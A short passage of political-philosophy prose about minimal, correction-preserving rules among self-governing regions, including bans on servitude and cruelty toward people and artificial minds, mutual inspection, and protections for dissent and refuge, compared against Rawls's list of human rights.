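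Because either mistake could be permanent, it makes sense to enforce very few rules but to be strict about anything that would prevent later correction. The regions could ban servitude and cruelty everywhere, with artificial minds protected too, and let independent inspectors check compliance. They could also protect dissent, guarantee that people who leave one region have somewhere to go, and agree to renegotiate the rules at fixed intervals. Rawls's list of human rights includes freedom from slavery but not free expression or a guaranteed place of refuge. Those two protections would matter more in a world where a bad government might never fall.

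These rules would still interfere with self-government. A religious region might want to raise its children without contact with unbelievers, and it would see a duty to let them hear about other regions as an attack on its way of life. Arden would have to admit inspectors too, since its own companies might be building minds that come close to being persons, and it could not reasonably send inspectors to Tarn while refusing them itself.
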